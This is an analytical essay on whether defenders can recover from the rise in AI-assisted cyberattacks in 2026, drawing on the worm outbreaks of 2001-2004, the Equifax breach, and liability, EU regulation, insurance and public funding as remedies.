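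Anthropic made a version of this argument when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect defence to dominate in the long run but warn that the transition "will be fraught". They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. When fuzzers came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws, and attackers did. But fuzzers are now a standard way to protect important open-source software.

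The fuzzing precedent fits software flaws much better than cloud accounts. AI agents try stolen keys and search a company's old code for passwords, which fuzzers can't do. Well-funded projects also run fuzzers on open-source software for the benefit of all its users, but nobody does the same for the settings of a small company's cloud account.

The NCSC's Richard Horne took a similar view that April. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, he wrote that the long-term effect could be positive if suppliers use AI to remove flaws throughout a product's life, but that the transition brings immediate risks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the forecast because it sells models that defenders would need. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic could also gain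 from the publicity around a dangerous model, but still expects defenders to have the advantage eventually.

Others are less sure. Goldstein writes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that it is unclear whether defenders can protect so many vulnerable targets in time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) suggest in *Sovereign by necessity* that the immediate problem may be AI finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Both doubts are mainly about the third premise, that most organisations will install the defences.

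### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that attackers are adopting AI faster than defenders. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX within about a month of its release, while Chismon was still telling organisations in September not to rely on autonomous defence.

Defensive tools are improving, at least for finding weaknesses. Martin reports that the British government extended a four-week trial of frontier models, Project DROMOS, to live government systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues". But defenders can lose access to such tools. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before giving foreigners its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost them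 without warning. Newer Anthropic models were publicly available by September. Even so, a defender who builds a security system around one foreign model risks losing access to it, a risk that attackers using downloaded models don't face.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Carlini and colleagues themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which would have favoured defenders. A month later this was no longer true of the company's best model, Mythos Preview. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of its protections absent, Mythos Preview built 181 working attacks, whereas Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to expect progress to stop there.

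Without a plateau, some defenders may never catch up. Suppose a model that opens new ways in appears every *m* months, and an organisation needs *a* months to adjust to each one. Then, up to a maximum of 100%,

share of time exposed = *a* / *m*

If a new model arrives every six months, an organisation that takes one month to adjust is exposed for a sixth of the time, one that takes three months is exposed half the time, and one that takes nine is always exposed. The two large jumps of 2026, Mythos Preview in April and GPT-6 Astra by October, were roughly six months apart. Attackers who wait for open-weight models get each advance later, but the advances may come just as often.

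The formula assumes that adjusting to one model doesn't protect against the next, which is plausible for software flaws. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a hypervisor but could not turn it into a working break-in. If the hypervisor's maker is slow to fix such a flaw, a stronger model may succeed. The assumption is much less plausible for keys and permissions. Once a customer cancels a key, it stays useless however capable the attacker's model is, so customers can make lasting progress there.

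When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential software flaws it had found, partly because people were checking the most serious reports before passing them on. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers early access through Project Glasswing. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that defending the world's systems "might take years", while AI would probably advance substantially within months. In the later *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it predicted that model releases would become "increasingly high-stakes". These statements fit repeated damaging periods at least as well as a single one.

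### What officials forecast and what happened

In January 2024 the NCSC said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years. In May 2025 it predicted a growing divide by 2027 between organisations that could keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that could not.

The most quoted forecast came on 22 June 2026 from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (2026), an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their leaders expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." On 3 November, Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

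| Forecast | Made in | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More attacks, with greater impact, within two years | January 2024 | Insurance claims rose modestly in 2025, but AI's share of the rise is unknown |
| A growing divide between organisations by 2027 | May 2025 | In Europe, Chubb's claims rose sharply among small businesses and fell to a five-year low among larger ones |
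| A transformation within months | June 2026 | Record patching by September, and a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks by November |
| An unprecedented rise in the coming months | November 2026 | Too early to judge |

The officials have been right about the direction. Their timing is harder to assess, because "months" could mean three or twenty, and the Five Eyes agencies didn't say what they would count as a transformation. In late September, when Martin reported that nobody had yet seen attacks rise in line with patches, a sceptic could fairly have called the warning exaggerated, but by late November that judgement would have been premature.

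On 3 November 2026, experts had still not observed exploitation rising to match the number of flaws found. On 24 November, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. These statements can both be true, because attacks on old passwords and faulty settings can multiply without any increase in attacks on newly discovered flaws. Victims also take weeks to discover and report an intrusion, so official statements describe the recent past. If an agency announces the end of the transition, the announcement will probably come late too.

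A count of incidents would be more useful than descriptions such as "marked" or "unprecedented". Tabahriti (2026) reported in April that the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week. Comparing that with the weekly count for the winter would show whether the most serious cases had increased, although the comparison would leave out most thefts from small companies.

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends the agency's forecasts to 2028. Martin reports that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then. British intelligence analysts use that phrase to mean a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. The agency also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their operations. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*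 adds that attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028. The ARTEX attacks suggest that 2028 is too late an estimate.

None of these forecasts includes a date for recovery. The Five Eyes leaders say only that AI will improve defence "over time". In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected keeping pace with frontier AI to be critical to security for the next decade, which suggests it does not expect a short transition.

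### When there are not enough people to respond

The tripling of requests to Wiz's incident response team seems to have been part of a wider rise in demand. In November 2026 McCarthy and Ramati wrote that demand was overwhelming response teams across the industry, and cited Wall Street Journal reporting on hacked companies that had to wait for help. Wiz's own growth might explain part of its increase, but it would not explain a shortage of responders across several firms.

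When responders are in short supply, a short surge in attacks can do damage for a long time. Suppose the response firms in a country can handle 100 cases a month and normally receive 90. Requests triple to 270 a month for three months. The firms fall behind by 170 cases a month, so 510 companies are waiting when the surge ends. If requests then return to 90 a month, the firms clear only ten waiting cases a month, and the queue takes more than four years to disappear.

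In practice the queue would shrink faster, because response firms would hire more people and some victims would give up or manage alone. AI can also do some of the work, such as reading logs and drafting reports. But an intruder may still have access while the victim waits. Large companies often pay in advance for a guaranteed response, so the companies at the back of the queue are likely to be small ones with no security staff of their own. The specialists who respond to intrusions also do much of the preventive work, so every week they spend on an intrusion delays repairs elsewhere.

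### The Windows worms of 2001 to 2004

Automated attacks also rose suddenly in the early 2000s, and a recovery followed. The attacks came from worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without anyone's help. In July 2001 Code Red infected about 359,000 machines running Microsoft's web server software in less than 14 hours. In January 2003 SQL Slammer reached most of the machines it could infect within ten minutes. Blaster and Sasser then spread through ordinary Windows computers. Before each of these worms appeared, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used.

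| Worm | Fix released | Worm appeared | Time available to install the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 2001 | July 2001 | About 4 weeks |
| SQL Slammer | July 2002 | January 2003 | 6 months |
| Blaster | July 2003 | August 2003 | 26 days |
| Sasser | April 2004 | April 2004 | 17 days |
| Conficker | October 2008 | November 2008 | About 4 weeks |
| WannaCry | March 2017 | May 2017 | 2 months |

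Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told staff in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features, and the company stopped most Windows development for about two months to look for flaws. In October 2003 it began releasing fixes on a fixed day each month so that customers could plan for them. In August 2004 an update to Windows XP turned on a firewall by default and pressed users to accept automatic updates. This was probably the most important change, because it made millions of people safer without requiring them to learn anything about security.

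About three years passed between Code Red and that update. Large worms became rarer afterwards, but Conficker infected millions of computers from late 2008, and WannaCry struck hundreds of thousands in 2017. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, although its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Security improved for people who received the new defaults, but some organisations were still exposed to the same kind of attack 13 years later.

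The present case differs from the worm outbreaks in several ways, most of which make it harder to deal with. Microsoft could change the default settings on most of the world's personal computers, but no company controls all the keys and roles that cloud customers have created. A worm repeated the same attack until somebody rewrote it, whereas an AI agent tries another when one attack fails. Worms also slowed networks and crashed machines, so everyone could see when an outbreak was over, but a thief who copies a database has no reason to let anyone notice. When worms became harder to write, many criminals moved to quieter work, such as stealing bank logins.

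A provider of hosted software can now install a fix for all its customers within hours, whereas many Windows users in 2003 had to download one over a telephone line. AI can also help write the fix. Recovery could therefore be quicker than three years for hosted services and slower for anything that customers configure themselves. A transition of a few months still looks unlikely, since even Microsoft, which was rich and controlled the software, needed much longer during the worm years.

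### Why some organisations may not recover

Murphy and Stone argue that the debate over whether AI favours attack or defence overlooks most companies. Theories on this question assume that defenders notice a growing threat and spend more to meet it. Large technology firms do, because their business depends on security and they have the staff. Trailing-edge organisations don't reliably do either. For them, Murphy and Stone think the useful question is how much AI adds to the risk they already face from poor defences.

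The main example is Equifax, a US credit reporting agency. In March 2017 the makers of a free web toolkit announced a serious flaw in it, and the US government alerted Equifax. Staff installed the fix on the systems they knew about but missed one old web application. Chinese state hackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice them. The hackers stole records on about 148 million Americans.

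Equifax knew of the danger. An audit years earlier had found eight faults in how it installed fixes, and had recommended automatic patching tools and an accurate list of the company's systems. Equifax had not carried out the recommendations when the hackers broke in, even though its competitor Experian had suffered a similar theft a few years before. AI that kept a complete list of Equifax's systems might have helped, if managers had paid for it and let it make changes. Better AI for finding flaws would not have helped much, because the company already knew about the flaw.

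The case also shows that recovery may be slow, because companies tend to wait for an attack before spending more on security. Suppose 1,000 such organisations improve only after a breach of their own. If 5% of the unimproved ones suffer a breach each year, 774 are still unimproved after five years. If AI raises the rate to 20%, only 328 are. The transition is faster in this model only because 672 organisations have lost data rather than 226, which harms more people.

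That is too pessimistic for some companies. Managers do sometimes learn from another company's breach, and a small firm can move to a hosted application and leave patching to the provider. Murphy and Stone accept that large providers' spending partly protects their customers, but argue that many customers still run enough of their own software and equipment to need separate protection. Their argument is strongest for companies that rent machines, and weakest for a business that keeps everything in one hosted application and requires a second factor for every login.

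The standard of security that trailing-edge organisations need to meet is also rising. Murphy and Stone expect AI to turn announced flaws into working attacks sooner, find similar flaws near newly fixed ones, and identify vulnerable systems faster. They conclude that these organisations have to patch faster than the best-defended companies do today and run more resilient software. They direct recommendations at governments as well as at the organisations, which seems right because organisations that couldn't follow their own auditors' advice are unlikely to follow recommendations in a research paper.

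Customers that manage their own cloud machines and permissions without trained staff are the most likely to stay exposed. Customers of small hosting platforms may also stay exposed without knowing it, because they depend on how well the platform protects its own keys.

### Safer settings from the provider

Cloud providers can help these customers fastest, because default settings protect even people who never read security advice. Since April 2023, for example, Amazon has blocked public access to new storage folders unless the customer chooses otherwise. After the 2024 thefts, Snowflake made two-factor login the default for people in new accounts.

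Both changes initially left older accounts and folders as they were, and trailing-edge organisations have a lot of old ones. Providers hesitate to change these because a program may depend on the unsafe setting, and the customer will blame the provider if that program stops working. A provider can reduce that risk by giving a year's notice, then switching the setting off for an hour so that customers discover what breaks, and later switching it off for good. Some customers would still complain, but a provider that waits for every customer to agree will leave the weakest accounts unprotected, because nobody is looking after those accounts to give that agreement.

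### Liability and European rules

Companies underspend on security partly because other people bear much of the harm from breaches. Suppose protection costs a company $30,000 a year and lowers its yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 1%. A breach would cost the company $500,000 and its customers another $1 million. The protection saves the company an average of $20,000 a year, less than it costs, but saves the company and its customers $60,000 combined. If the law made the company pay more than a quarter of its customers' losses, the protection would be worth buying for the company. Equifax agreed to pay at least $380 million, only about $2.60 for each person whose records it lost.

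Software makers face a similar problem. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC wrote in 2025 that the industry knows how to build secure products but has too little commercial incentive to do so. Martin reports that the British government's autumn 2026 budget included plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Any law would come well after the consultation, so the plans are unlikely to affect attacks in 2027.

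The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold there. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, the act's main requirements will oblige manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. These requirements are well suited to the weaknesses described here, but they take effect more than a year after the autumn attacks and mostly don't apply to products already on the market.

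Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires cloud providers to report significant incidents on a similar timetable, with a final report within a month of the notification. It generally exempts small firms, so a hosting platform with 20 staff may not be covered even if it stores keys for thousands of customers. A day's notice is also too slow to stop thieves from using stolen keys, which they may test within half an hour. Reporting is more useful for showing governments how many attacks there are, which would help them tell a temporary surge from a lasting rise.

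EU countries also have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product. A consumer will be able to claim compensation when defective software destroys or corrupts personal files, and a maker's failure to supply security updates can count as a defect. But consumers can't claim under these rules for a loss of privacy alone, so someone whose medical records leak has to rely on data protection law.

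Product rules also don't cover many cloud breaches that happen because the customer left an access key in its code or gave a role too many permissions. Making the software's manufacturer pay for these breaches would be unfair unless its default settings made the mistake likely. Making the customer pay is fairer, but a small company may go bankrupt before it compensates anyone.

### Insurance, regulators and public money

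An insurer can refuse to cover a company that has no second factor on its logins, or charge it more, which gives the company a financial reason to fix weak security before a breach. But if the law doesn't make a company compensate its customers, its insurer won't have to either, and the premium will leave out most of the harm. Insurers also depend on their policyholders not all claiming at once. A breach at one large provider could produce thousands of claims in a week, so insurers have reason to cap or exclude such losses. Many of the companies that most need this pressure don't buy cyber insurance.

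Regulators can press the organisations they supervise. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury's *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* tells British financial firms to consider automated defences that work about as fast as AI-driven attacks. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services that Ofcom expects them to follow the NCSC's advice on frontier AI. A bank that ignores such a statement can expect questions from its regulators. A dental practice or an online shop has no comparable supervisor checking its cloud account, although data protection law applies to both.

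Public money could help some of them. Martin reports that the British government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. Britain has roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees, so £70 million is about £50 for each. That would not pay for repairs, but it might pay for much of the work of finding exposed systems, since AISI's search of its own cloud platform cost under £150 and a check from the outside is simpler.

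The centre would then have to get the weaknesses fixed. It could write to a company about an exposed key, but the message may go to an address that nobody reads, or look like a scam. Working through cloud providers would be more reliable, because they know who owns each account and can restrict a key themselves. Amazon already blocks some high-risk actions for certain customer keys it finds in public code, though the keys otherwise keep working. Extending this to every key that a public scan finds would protect customers who never respond, but it would also occasionally stop a program that somebody still needs.
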